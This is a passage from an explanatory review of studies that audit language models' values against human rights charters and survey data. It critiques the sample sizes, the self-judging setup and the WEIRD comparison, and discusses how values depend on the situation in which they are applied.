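GPT-4 had the fewest violations under every charter, so that result doesn't depend on the choice of list. But the worst model was BLOOM under the Universal Declaration, GPT-3.5 under the Southeast Asian charter, and Llama-3 under the Arab and African charters, where BLOOM had the second-lowest rate. Zhou and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across charters and mark Llama-3 as the worst under the Southeast Asian charter, although their own figure for GPT-3.5 is higher.

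The differences between the models are small. The percentages imply about 350 answers per model, so the gap between BLOOM and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration is only about 13 answers. GPT-4, BLOOM and Qwen also served as the three judges, so each helped judge its own answers. When two of the researchers checked a sample of 150 answers by hand, the judges were right about 91% of the time. At that rate, they would misjudge about 30 of each model's answers.

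An auditor who used only the Universal Declaration would have identified BLOOM as the worst model and seen no sign that this result depended on the choice of list. Publishing all four rows, as Zhou and colleagues did, lets readers see which conclusions hold across lists.

### Would less Western values be worse?

Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether making models less WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) has drawbacks. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely its answers matched those of the population, then compared this with rankings of how WEIRD the countries were. GPT-3.5 was the most WEIRD model and BLOOM the least. The researchers conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violate human rights.

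That range fits only a comparison with GPT-4, whose rate was 3.7 percentage points lower than BLOOM's and 2.1 lower than Qwen's. Qwen's rate was 0.1 points higher than GPT-3.5's, a difference of less than one answer. GPT-3.5 also agreed that a man should always know where his girlfriend or wife is, and that men should be the ones to provide for the family. With only five models, GPT-4's lead could easily come from its greater ability or its safety training.

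Some of the answers judged to be violations were factual claims, not endorsements. When the survey asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in "this country's elections", GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often". The judges counted this as a violation of political rights, but it may be true.

The survey's human answers support the concern better than the comparison of models does. In New Zealand, 91% of people said it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A developer who trained a model to match each country's majority opinion would sometimes train it to excuse violence.

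This is a strong argument against copying every population's values into a model, but not against including more values in an audit, because describing a value doesn't endorse it. Curry and colleagues' codebook lists avenging a relative's death as a family value, so readers can learn where people approve of revenge without approving of it themselves. If an audit's list has no category for a husband's authority, auditors could miss that a model promotes it. Auditors can first record which values a model expresses, then judge whether it should express them.

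The second step needs a standard, and no standard is neutral either. Arzberger and colleagues note that some critics consider human rights intrinsically Western. Zhou and colleagues answer that the regional charters share core principles such as dignity and equality, although the African charter gives more weight to collective rights. These shared principles make some judgments easier to defend, but auditors should still name the charter they used.

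### Values that depend on the situation

Arzberger and colleagues raise a more basic objection to value lists. They argue that a value has no exact meaning apart from the situation in which someone applies it, and that situations can change three things:

- What the value means: fairness can mean doing the most for the worst-off, or treating like cases alike.
- How to achieve it: a bank that wants to protect the worst-off should avoid loans that people can't repay, while a hospital should avoid missing an illness.
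- How much it matters compared with others: people and organizations differ in how they weigh protection from hate speech against free speech.

Two models could have the same fairness score and still treat people very differently if "fairness" means different things. The paper that argues this has no experiment, but its examples are convincing, and the newer moral questionnaire supports its point about meaning by separating equality from proportionality.

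Arzberger and colleagues accept that situations have much in common, and don't conclude that each one needs its own values. They even suggest basing values on a general principle, such as creating the greatest happiness. Auditors could therefore keep their list but record the situation alongside each label, such as whether the user was asking about a loan, an illness or a family dispute.

Comparing values across situations would require more data. If Obi and colleagues had divided their 6,501 texts among ten kinds of situation, each kind would have included, on average, about 20 of the 203 texts on Justice. The likely sampling error on a count of 20 is about 9 in either direction, so an auditor could detect only large differences between situations.
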